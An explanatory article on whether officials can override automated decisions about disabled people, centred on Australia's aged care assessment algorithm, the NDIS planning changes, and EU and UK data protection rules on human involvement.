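# Human override of automated decisions about disabled people in public services

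## What it means to override an automated decision

Public bodies in many countries use computer systems to work out who gets home care, disability support, benefits and other services, and how much they get. An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system wholly or mainly determines, whether by applying fixed rules or by using patterns learned from past cases. An override happens when someone with the authority to do so replaces the system's output in a single case with a different decision.

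Some automated decisions treat disabled people unfairly, and some don't account for their needs. Australia is now debating whether the law should require that a person can override such decisions, and how to word that requirement. *A new framework for automated decision-making in government*, a policy paper that an Australian member of parliament published in 2026, cites reports that the government calculates aged care and disability support packages with no human decision-maker able to override the result.

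### From a form to a decision

Most of these decisions start with questions, which an assessor asks on a visit or by telephone, or the person answers on a form. The answers go into fixed fields, and the system may add data from other agencies' records. The Australian Department of Health's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) offline form* (2024), which assessors use for older people who ask for government-funded care, is 61 pages long. It has tick boxes for what led the person to make contact, such as a fall, a hospital discharge or a change in care needs. Anyone who ticks "Other" has 500 characters to explain.

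Next, a set of rules or a statistical model turns the answers into a result. HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site, reported that an algorithm uses what the assessor enters to assign one of eight levels of funding for ongoing home support. The department says this is a rule-based process, not artificial intelligence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, covers both systems that calculate a payment from a formula in legislation and systems that use machine learning to make predictions. The difference affects how a system goes wrong, but it matters much less to someone who wants a wrong result changed.

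Last, the result takes effect, either by itself or once an official approves it.

Information is lost early in this process if the form has no field for it. Suppose a woman has multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system whose symptoms can vary greatly from day to day. The assessor visits on a good day, and the woman walks to the door, makes tea and truthfully says that she dressed herself that morning. On a bad day she cannot get out of bed without help, but the form has no field for fluctuation. The system grants her 14 hours of care a week, although she needs 25.

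MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, made a similar complaint in April 2026, objecting that the aged care system assesses people "based on how they present on one day". Motor neurone disease gets steadily worse and multiple sclerosis often comes and goes, so an assessment on a single day is misleading for both.

### Systems that decide and systems that advise

A computer can make a decision outright, recommend one to an official, summarise the file, or establish some of the facts by matching data. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, counts all of these as automated decision-making. In a narrower sense, a decision is automated when the system sets its content, and whether it does so depends on what the official can do and actually does.

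Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by the person's causal role. A person is a "gate" if the system cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Someone whose signature is required is a gate, even if signing has become routine.

A person who must approve a decision may have no power to change it. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, is changing how it sets budgets. An assessor will hold a structured conversation with the disabled person and write a report, and a set formula will turn the report into a budget. The NDIS's *a new way of planning* promises that trained staff will always approve the plans. Guardian Australia reported from an internal briefing that staff will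 have no discretion to amend them. Both statements can be true. In *AI in the NDIS*, Mick Barrett reduces the matter to one question: "Can a human being change the number?" The government first planned the new assessments for mid-2026, but they are now due from April 2027.

In the reverse case, officials have the power to decide but do not use it, so the system in effect decides. From early 2016 Revenue NSW, the New South Wales revenue office, used an automated process to issue garnishee orders, which take unpaid fines out of a person's bank account. iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system* reports that counsel advised the state Ombudsman this was unlawful because no authorised person had gone through any process of reasoning. The agency added a manual step in March 2019, but counsel found that insufficient too. According to the Ombudsman, quoted by FST Media,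 reviewers approved an order without considering the debtor's file if all the "traffic lights" on a summary sheet were green.

Gerard Quinn (2021), in *Rights of persons with disabilities*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, describes arrangements in which a human is nominally in place but accepts the machine's output uncritically. In 2023 an Amsterdam court held that purely symbolic human involvement did not stop a system from counting as fully automated, according to Privacy International's *Protecting persons with disabilities in a digitised world*. The Council of Europe's *Accessibility and Quality of Care* lists lack of time and resources as possible reasons for such deference, alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

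Legal responsibility is a separate matter. OPC tells agencies that a law authorising automated decisions must name a natural person, by title, who bears ultimate responsibility. The law usually does this by treating the system's decisions as that person's own. A department head may therefore legally count as having made thousands of decisions that nobody in the department has read.

### Override, review, appeal, human alternative and halt

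People often use "review", "appeal", "human alternative" and "halt" loosely, but a law that provides for one may not provide for another. In a review, a person re-examines an automated decision. An appeal is a review by a body independent of the one that made the decision. A human alternative lets the affected person choose beforehand to have a human make or confirm the decision. A halt stops the use of a system for everyone.

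| | Who starts it | When | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | An official with authority over the case, unprompted or on request | Before or after the decision takes effect | The result in one case |
| Review | Usually the affected person, sometimes the agency | After the system has produced a result | Nothing by itself; it may end in an override |
| Appeal | The affected person | After the decision, often after an internal review | Depending on the statute, the result itself or only whether the agency must decide again |
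| Human alternative | The affected person | Before the decision | Who makes or confirms the decision |
| Halt | The agency, a regulator or a court | At any time | Whether the system goes on handling cases; earlier decisions stand unless someone reopens them |

In the case of the woman with multiple sclerosis, an assessor who sees the figure of 14 hours, knows it is too low and has the authority to change it can override the system by entering 25. She may never learn that this happened. If the assessor lacks that authority, she can ask for a review. If the second official looks carefully and still agrees with the system, she has had a review but no override. Baum and Laux distinguish interventions by whether they can come before an output takes effect. A later correction would leave her on 14 hours for some weeks or months.

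An appeal against an NDIS plan might achieve less than the person expects. Under the new planning method, people can still ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body, according to the Department of Health's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026). In December 2025, disability organisations objected that the tribunal would be unable to change a plan and could only send it back to the original decision-maker for reassessment (People with Disability Australia, *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*). If that decision-maker has no discretion either, a person could win at every stage without anyone having the power to change the plan's funding.

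An appeal can also follow an override, because the official who overrides the system may be wrong and the person may want to challenge the new decision. OPC asks drafters to settle whether a "substituted decision", meaning one that replaces the system's, is open to merits review, in which a tribunal considers the whole case afresh.

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a technical guide from the Canadian government's accessibility body, treats alternatives, appeals and halting as separate duties of an organisation. None of them can replace the others. A human alternative would let the woman choose, before her assessment, to have a person decide, but a person using the same form on the same good day may well arrive at 14 hours. Halting the system would protect later applicants but would not change her hours.

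### Three ways a decision can go wrong

An error of fact is the simplest failure. Suppose the assessor had recorded that the woman lives with a partner who looks after her, when she lives alone. The remedy is to correct the entry and rerun the calculation. Nobody has to depart from the rules, so a right to correct one's data is often enough without any override.

Every entry in the example is true, including that she dressed herself that morning, and the system applied its rule to the answers correctly. The result is still wrong for her, and rerunning the calculation will always produce 14 hours. This is an unaccommodating decision, meaning one that applies a general rule correctly but fails to adjust it to a person's disability when it should. An accommodation is an individual adjustment to a rule, process or service that a disabled person needs. Some laws call it a "reasonable adjustment"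 or "reasonable modification". Here it could be a second visit on a bad day, or permission for the assessor to count her worst days as well as her best. Quinn describes accommodation as an individualised process that requires detailed consideration of the person's circumstances. He adds that the duty can also be anticipatory, so an organisation that can foresee a difficulty should not wait for a disabled person to run into it.

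The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that legislators give officials discretion so that agencies can tailor outcomes to people's unique circumstances. Where the law leaves no discretion, officials cannot accommodate a disabled person unless someone has the power to override the result.

An inequitable decision treats a disabled person worse than others without justification. Sometimes the unfairness is visible in the system's design. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare system in Pittsburgh, used disability status to calculate risk, according to Privacy International. More often the unfairness appears only when someone compares many cases. To extend the invented example, suppose an auditor finds 200 people whose clinicians all put their need at 25 hours a week. The 100 with stable conditions receive 24 hours on average, and the 100 with fluctuating conditions receive 17. Nobody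 could see that gap in a single decision letter, because some people with stable conditions also received 17 hours and some with fluctuating ones received 24. By contrast, anyone who asks about the woman's bad days can see the failure to accommodate her from her case alone.

MND Australia reported a pattern of this sort in August 2026, when it found that assessments had placed people with motor neurone disease across almost the entire range of funding levels. The spread does not prove unfairness, since people at different stages of the disease need different amounts of help, but nobody could have noticed it from one file. Agencies may delete the data needed to compare cases, or never collate them, partly out of concern for privacy. Quinn warns that it can then be nearly impossible to establish whether discrimination occurred.

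A decision can be both unaccommodating and inequitable, as the decision about the woman would be if the auditor's figures were correct. An override would give her the missing 11 hours, but the other people with fluctuating conditions would each still need an override, or a better form.

### Far from the average

Disabled people differ from most of the population and from one another. Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability human rights scholar, points out in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that disability arises from the interaction between an impairment and the barriers a person faces, which makes data about it hard to standardise. The category also divides into small subgroups, and people within each subgroup vary widely.

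Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has spent decades asking people what they need to thrive. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, she describes the plotted answers as a "human starburst". Some 80 per cent of the points fall in the central 20 per cent of the space, and the other 20 per cent are scattered across the rest, far from the centre and from each other. Disabled people's needs are mostly among these scattered points. The starburst depicts her own data and is not a measured law of populations, but it explains why a finding that holds for the average person can be wrong for someone whose needs are far from average.

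Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard from a committee that Treviranus chaired, calls the resulting harm "statistical discrimination". It defines this as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data. According to the definition, proportional representation in the data cannot fix this harm.

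If 200 of 100,000 past care records concern people whose needs change greatly from day to day, and such people make up 0.2 per cent of the population, the data represent them in proportion. A model that gets all 200 wrong and everyone else right is still 99.8 per cent accurate, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy has little reason to look further. Duell-Piening quotes a 2019 warning by Guo and colleagues that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the training data include them.

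A developer may be able to reduce the error by collecting extra records from a rare group, beyond its share of the population, or by measuring accuracy separately for disabled people, as the Canadian guide of 2024 recommends. Neither step helps when the form has no field for the relevant information. Even a million assessments made on good days contain nothing about the bad ones. Collecting more data also creates a privacy risk, because unusual records are easier to trace back to a person, even without a name attached, as a Verfassungsblog contributor notes.

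Harm is hard to prove when it affects few people. An agency that asks for statistically significant evidence may never get it for a rare condition, and may then dismiss the few complaints it receives as anecdotes. The Inclusive Design Research Centre therefore recommends collecting individual reports of harm alongside the statistics.

Economists use "statistical discrimination" in a different sense. In the models that *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) reviews, a decision-maker who cannot observe a trait of an individual, such as skill, estimates it from statistics about the person's group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) gives a formal test, which is whether two people with the same observable result but different identities receive different estimates of their productivity, and so different wages. A chapter in *Fairness and Nondiscrimination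 in AI Systems* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022) words the complaint that fits this sense as "Don't judge me by my group!" The woman with multiple sclerosis has nearly the opposite complaint, because the system judged her by a majority she does not resemble and did not account for the condition that sets her apart.

The two senses overlap in one version of the economists' theory, which goes back to Edmund Phelps in 1972. In that version, the groups may be equally able on average, but the available evidence is less informative about members of one group. A single home visit, for example, is much less informative about someone whose condition fluctuates than about someone whose condition is stable.

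## How Australia removed the override from aged care assessments

Until late 2025, an Australian assessor who disagreed with the computer's assessment of an older person's needs could replace its result. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have not been able to do this for ongoing home support, and debate about restoring the power continued through most of 2026. The change matters to disabled people partly because the NDIS does not accept new applicants aged 65 or over, so someone who develops motor neurone disease at 70 depends on the aged care system.

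### How the tool sets a funding class

In February 2021 a royal commission, a type of public inquiry, recommended that Australia replace its two aged care assessment programs with one. The government responded by introducing the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, an assessor uses the tool to record answers about the person's abilities and circumstances. If those answers indicate a need, the assessor adds one or more of 11 standard clinical questionnaires, such as a memory test or a depression scale.

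The classification algorithm then processes the answers in three layers. The first covers what the person can do. The second covers how well their needs are already met, so two people who cannot shower alone may get different results if one of them has help. The third covers "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complicated than that of others with the same abilities and help. It uses regression equations, formulas that give each factor a weight estimated from past cases. The result is a funding class for ongoing home support, which can be one of the eight Support at Home levels, a place in the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or nothing. A separate algorithm decides the person's priority for Support at Home, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

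Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, a human "assessment delegate" decides the person's class, acting on the assessor's work. The delegate is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since no decision can be made without one. But the delegate must follow the criteria for each class in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, and so can only issue the result the tool has produced.

An applicant could not have checked that result against the rules. According to an internal email of 19 October 2025, the rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but omit the regression equations. Two people with the same abilities and help could get different classes, and even a lawyer could not have worked out why from the published law.

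### What the 22,002 trial assessments were for

Officials defending the tool often mention that it is based on data from more than 22,000 assessments, collected in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. The pilot's main purpose was to gather a large sample that the department could use to refine the classification system. The department also wanted the data for budget costings.

Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the data for the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, and its report is among the released papers. It did not examine the model that the department was building from the data. It mainly assessed whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024-25. Its scope did not include whether the system could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry said it would be prudent to run such a system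 for a while without letting it affect anyone's funding, and it understood that substantial testing would come first. The results of that testing were meant to settle, among other things, how far a human would keep the final say.

The pilot also produced less data on some conditions than its size suggests. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression, or at most about 660 people for each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for those questionnaires. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. Anyone estimating how much extra help people need because of incontinence or depression would have had only hundreds of cases to work from, and presumably far fewer for a rare condition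 like motor neurone disease.

In 2023, people tried out the set of questions, but nobody tested whether the finished algorithm could set funding levels by itself. This helps explain why two accounts of the testing seem to conflict. The department cites 22,000 live trials. According to Aged Care Guide, an Australian information site for older people, it emerged at a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials, that the algorithm had never had a trial before its rollout.

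The department's better argument rests on the more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024-25, the last full financial year before the override was removed. It says these assessments led to changes in the algorithm. Comparing the tool's results with the decisions that assessors and delegates made would show how often the two differed, in which direction, and for whom.

### October 2025

The released papers show that a senior official circulated agreed points on the override on 14 October 2025. By 16 October the department had drafted a message to its assessment workforce about a new edition of the assessment manual. On 31 October, the day before the new Act and the Support at Home program were due to start, officials telephoned the assessment organisations with a script.

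According to the script, an assessor who planned to recommend ongoing home support had to accept the tool's outcome. The draft message told assessors, for example, not to use the override function to move someone from level 3 to level 4. They could still override the tool to recommend some short-term services (restorative care, transition care and the end-of-life pathway), or to recommend residential care without ongoing home support.

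The override button stayed in the software, but anyone who pressed it had to give a reason. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor its use from 1 November and to raise any improper use with assessment organisations as part of contract management. The department promised to be "supportive and educational", but *Aged care single assessment system*, an Australian National Audit Office note on a possible audit, puts the contracts at $1.5 billion over five years, so an organisation would have had reason to stop assessors who kept pressing the button.

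In public the department described the change as a clarification, but one question in the questions and answers it prepared for its staff began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors would still use their judgement when they filled in the tool. Another question was whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people. The answer was that they could not, but should consider using culturally appropriate questionnaires.

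Two justifications appear in these papers. One is consistency, that people with similar needs should get similar funding. The other is that the law left no choice, because section 81-10 is "prescriptive" and does not permit a class other than the tool's. The Liberal senator Paul Scarr disputed the second in *Senate Speech* in March 2026, arguing that section 81-10 doesn't mention overriding and that only the user guide forbids it. He may be right about the wording, but this does little to help an assessor. If the Act obliges delegates to apply fixed criteria, they can't depart from them unless the law gives them the power to do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later took the same view as the department on this point. The legal argument still doesn't explain why the government wrote criteria that left no room for exceptions.

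HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, called the resulting system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. It also reported that assessors had been told they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Aged Care Guide reports that the department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before it withdrew the override, and telephone calls on the eve of the change hardly count as consultation.

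### Complaints, and what the review figures show

On 9 February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Scarr told the Senate about a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support. By July Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*). Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight.

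A collection of bad cases does not show how common they are, so people on both sides have looked to the reviews. An older person who disagrees with a classification, or their registered supporter, has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. People lodged 989 such requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25. The department had finalised 606 of them by early June 2026. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes for most of these:

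| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

Reviewers either upheld or changed the decision in 224 cases, and they changed it in 132 of those, or 59 per cent. These figures do not show that the tool is wrong more often than it is right, mainly because the people who ask for a review are a small and unusual group.

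The share of reviews that succeed is compatible with almost any error rate. Suppose a tool decides 100,000 cases and gets 5,000 wrong, and that 150 people with wrong results and 100 with right ones ask for a review. Reviewers who never make a mistake will change 60 per cent of the decisions they see, although the tool's error rate is 5 per cent. If the tool had got 20,000 cases wrong and the same 250 people had asked, the reviewers would still change 60 per cent. The 989 review requests equal fewer than one for every 200 assessments completed in 2024-25, and people who got too much funding had no reason to ask.

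The changed decisions are also hard to interpret. A reviewer must apply the same criteria as the delegate, so the class normally changes only if the answers do, perhaps because the assessor recorded something wrongly or new medical evidence has turned up. Many of the 132 may therefore reflect mistakes in filling out the form rather than a fault in the algorithm. The 92 affirmed decisions are just as hard to interpret. If the woman with multiple sclerosis had been in this system and asked for a review, the reviewer could have found every answer true and the rule correctly applied, and she would have been counted among the 92.

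Some of the 215 withdrawals may have happened because a new assessment gave people what they wanted, and others because people gave up, moved into a nursing home or died.

The rise from 170 requests to 989 is more informative, because it shows that something changed even without a new error rate. Losing the override is a plausible cause, since an assessor who could once have corrected a result on the spot now had to leave the older person to challenge it. But a new Act and a new funding program started on the same day, and publicity about the algorithm may have encouraged people to complain.

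According to an analysis published by Aged Care Insite, the tool must also often be wrong because it combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. If five questionnaires were each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 77 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because most people do not complete all 11 questionnaires and a small error in one score does not necessarily move a person into another class. The analysis's stronger point is that no studies have examined how well integrated assessments of this kind predict which services people go on to use or how they fare. Without such studies, neither the critics nor the department can say how accurate the tool is.

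### The override bill and the minister's alternative

The government's first response, in June 2026, was to let delegates send a completed assessment back to the assessor if they spotted an error. This helps when someone has ticked the wrong box, but not when every answer is correct and the result is still wrong. The government also set up a "rapid review" of how the system assigns priority, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade news site, confirmed that the review would not cover human oversight.

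Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, then put forward a bill known as the Restoring Human Override bill, co-sponsored by the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock. It would let qualified assessors overturn the tool's outcome if they believed it had underestimated a person's care needs or priority. They could raise a person's class but not lower it.

The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). That morning Rae announced an alternative. Under it, a delegate who doubted a result could escalate the case to the System Governor, the head of the health department, who would have discretion to decide it. Rae expected only a few people to need this, namely those whose circumstances the tool "doesn't neatly capture".

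Rae had also claimed that Ruston's bill would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and make people wait about five months longer for care. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. The cost estimate is also hard to reconcile with Rae's suggestion that the tool misjudges only a few people, since correcting those errors would not cost billions. The estimate makes sense only if assessors would move many people to higher classes, either because the tool is wrong far more often than Rae suggested or because assessors would be too generous. These two explanations call for opposite policies, and the data from 2024-25 could help distinguish between them.

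The claim about delay deserves some weight because the queue was already long. The ANAO counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. But an override need not add much delay if the assessor makes it during a visit that has to happen anyway, and sending cases to the head of a department looks slower.

A bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In July, Ruston urged the government to bring her bill to a vote there, but it had still not become law by late November. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reported that a Senate committee called at that time for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. The committee's interim report blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and for pushing people into hospital or residential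 care too early. Yesil, a doctor who writes about AI in health care, commented that an override would not fix the software flaws that caused the wrong results.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), which called human oversight, transparency and review essential. MND Australia also welcomed it, but its chief executive, Clare Sullivan, warned that the inquiry might miss the central issue if it examined only complaints and not the algorithm itself.

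The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the report found that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that the law gave them no authority to replace it. The report also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result.

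The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their annual income. One was that agencies using automated decisions should offer a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and publish their business rules and algorithms so that experts could examine them. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government had listed putting humans "back at the centre of human services" among its priorities.

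Critics of the aged care tool often compare it with Robodebt. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has done so because he says assessors cannot give a result different from the algorithm's. The comparison is fair on transparency and human judgement, but Robodebt had no legal basis, whereas the aged care rules require delegates to apply the tool's criteria. A court enforcing those rules would therefore not restore anyone's discretion.

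The Ombudsman said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more about it. A year earlier, the internal email of 19 October 2025 about the same Robodebt recommendation had said the algorithm was not a black box, so independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are defensible, because regression equations are easy to inspect, unlike the workings of a large neural network, but only for someone who has them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

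The main recommendation was legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Delegates could do this even if the tool had not set the level too low, so the power would be wider than the one in Ruston's bill, at least on paper. The bill refers instead to assessors, who, unlike delegates, have met the person.

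The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its narrower escalation process for complex cases. An ombudsman cannot compel an agency to do more. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) explains that the office can recommend action after finding that an agency behaved unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly, and can ask the agency to say by a certain date what it will do. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets classes and priorities, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

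Sullivan's warning was apt. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. The Ombudsman said the department's trials and consultations could not answer these questions either, because they concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The finding that the system was unreasonable therefore rests on poor explanation and the absence of any power to correct a bad result, and it would stand even if bad results were rare. The Australian Greens assert in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the algorithm consistently underassesses need. That may be true, but the Ombudsman's report is not evidence for it.

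### The same design in the NDIS

The NDIS is due to adopt a similar arrangement when its new planning method starts in April 2027. Critics now tend to treat the two systems as one issue. Weisenberger (2026) does so in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, published on a news site that is often hostile to the government. If the internal briefing that Guardian Australia reported is accurate, the two systems will be closely alike, because the staff who approve NDIS plans will have no more discretion over the amount than aged care delegates have over the class.

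How much of a check the NDIS staff's approval provides will depend on whether the law obliges them to apply the formula or only permits it. Section 78 obliges aged care delegates to apply the criteria in the rules. If NDIS staff are bound in the same way, managers won't be able to allow exceptions by rewriting a manual, and only Parliament or whoever makes the rules could restore discretion. If they are only permitted to use it, the agency could let them depart from the formula whenever it chose.

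The aged care reviews also give some idea of what a disabled person could expect from the tribunal, which disability organisations say will only be able to send a plan back for reassessment. Reassessment can help a great deal when the first assessor got something wrong, and the 132 changed decisions in aged care suggest that this is not unusual in cases where people complain. It would do little for someone whose condition fluctuates if both assessments fell on good days.

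## What laws and technical standards say about overriding automated decisions

Under Australia's aged care law, nobody may depart from the tool's result. Laws elsewhere offer more, but usually not a right to a different decision. European data protection rules let people ask for a human to review certain decisions. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require agencies to put systems in the charge of people with the authority to overrule them. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when the expected impact is high. Hardly any of these texts specify when an official should depart from a system's result, and their provisions on human involvement rarely mention disability.

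### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22, reproduced in its original UK version on the law firm Fieldfisher's page *Article 22*, gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". This right covers only decisions that have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as granting or refusing a benefit.

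An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Public bodies normally rely on the third, for which Article 22 does not list these rights. The GDPR's preamble names human intervention as one of the suitable safeguards, but the preamble is not legally binding on its own. A disabled person's right to human intervention in a benefits case therefore depends largely on national law.

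Under section 31a of Book X of Germany's Social Code, a social authority may issue a fully automated decision only if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated process would not pick up. This second rule would help the woman with multiple sclerosis more than a bare right to human intervention, because the form has no field for bad days and the rule covers that kind of omission.

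Article 22 is stricter about health data and other "special categories". A decision that uses them needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Nearly every disability assessment uses health data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU closed a loophole in Article 22 by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. Had the court agreed, the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation, because the bank would have had a duty to give one but lacked the information, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to provide it.

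The case was about a private contract, but the reasoning also fits an assessment body that passes a score to a benefits agency. If the outcome nearly always follows the score, Article 22 still covers the decision even when an official makes it. The Amsterdam ruling on purely symbolic human involvement, also from 2023, supports the same conclusion. The court set no threshold for how often officials must depart from a score before it stops being decisive.

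A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned a person's right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used their data, and that the formula alone was not enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to explain how different data would have changed the result. From such an explanation, the woman with multiple sclerosis could learn that she would have received more hours if she had needed help dressing that morning, but not that the form should have asked about other mornings.

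### The test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The new articles let an organisation automate a significant decision if it provides four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. The earlier articles started from a right to avoid such decisions. The change is smaller for disabled people than for most others, because the special-category restriction remains. An agency that uses health data still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest plus a basis in contract or law. Benefits agencies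 can often show a basis in law. Claimants are better off than under the EU text in one respect, because the four safeguards also cover decisions that a law authorises.

What makes involvement "meaningful" is the subject of draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

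- review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Someone has to review the decision in every case before the organisation applies it to the person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. European regulators have long taken a similar view of reviews carried out after an automated decision. The ICO has quoted guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the EU regulators' joint body, that a reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

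Several of the Australian arrangements would fail this test. Aged care delegates lack the discretion it requires, and the staff who approve NDIS plans may lack it too. The Revenue NSW reviewers had the authority but did not consider the debtor's file.

The ICO distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from human *intervention*, which is a review carried out afterwards at the person's request. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should have the original data, consider any new evidence and be able to change the result. The organisation must act on a request within one month, or three if the request is complex. The ICO also advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may mean the system is faulty.

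The Act gives people access to a reviewer who can change the decision, but it does not give the reviewer any new grounds for changing it. If benefit regulations set 14 hours of care for a certain set of answers, and every answer is correct, the reviewer could usually award 25 hours only if the benefit rules allowed some discretion or a duty in equality law applied to the amount itself.

The same Act has different rules for law enforcement and the intelligence services. Police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold the four safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so the person gets a review without having to ask. The test for the intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity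 to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions if an official could have stepped in, even if none did.

The UK test may still change. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful human involvement, and they can add safeguards. The ICO's guidance is not final either. The ICO planned to publish the finished version in winter 2026, and it will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The new Information Commission took over the ICO's role and powers on 30 September 2026, as the UK government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

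### What falls outside the rules

Because Article 22 and its UK replacement apply only to solely automated decisions, real human involvement removes the protections that come with them. Compare three ways in which a British agency might give the woman her 14 hours:

1. The system issues the decision by itself. She gets all four safeguards.
2. An official signs it but cannot change it. The decision is still solely automated, so she should get the same safeguards, provided that the agency admits the signature is a formality.
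3. An official with full authority spends ten minutes on her file and agrees with the system. The decision is no longer solely automated, and she has no right under these articles to information, intervention or a way to contest it.

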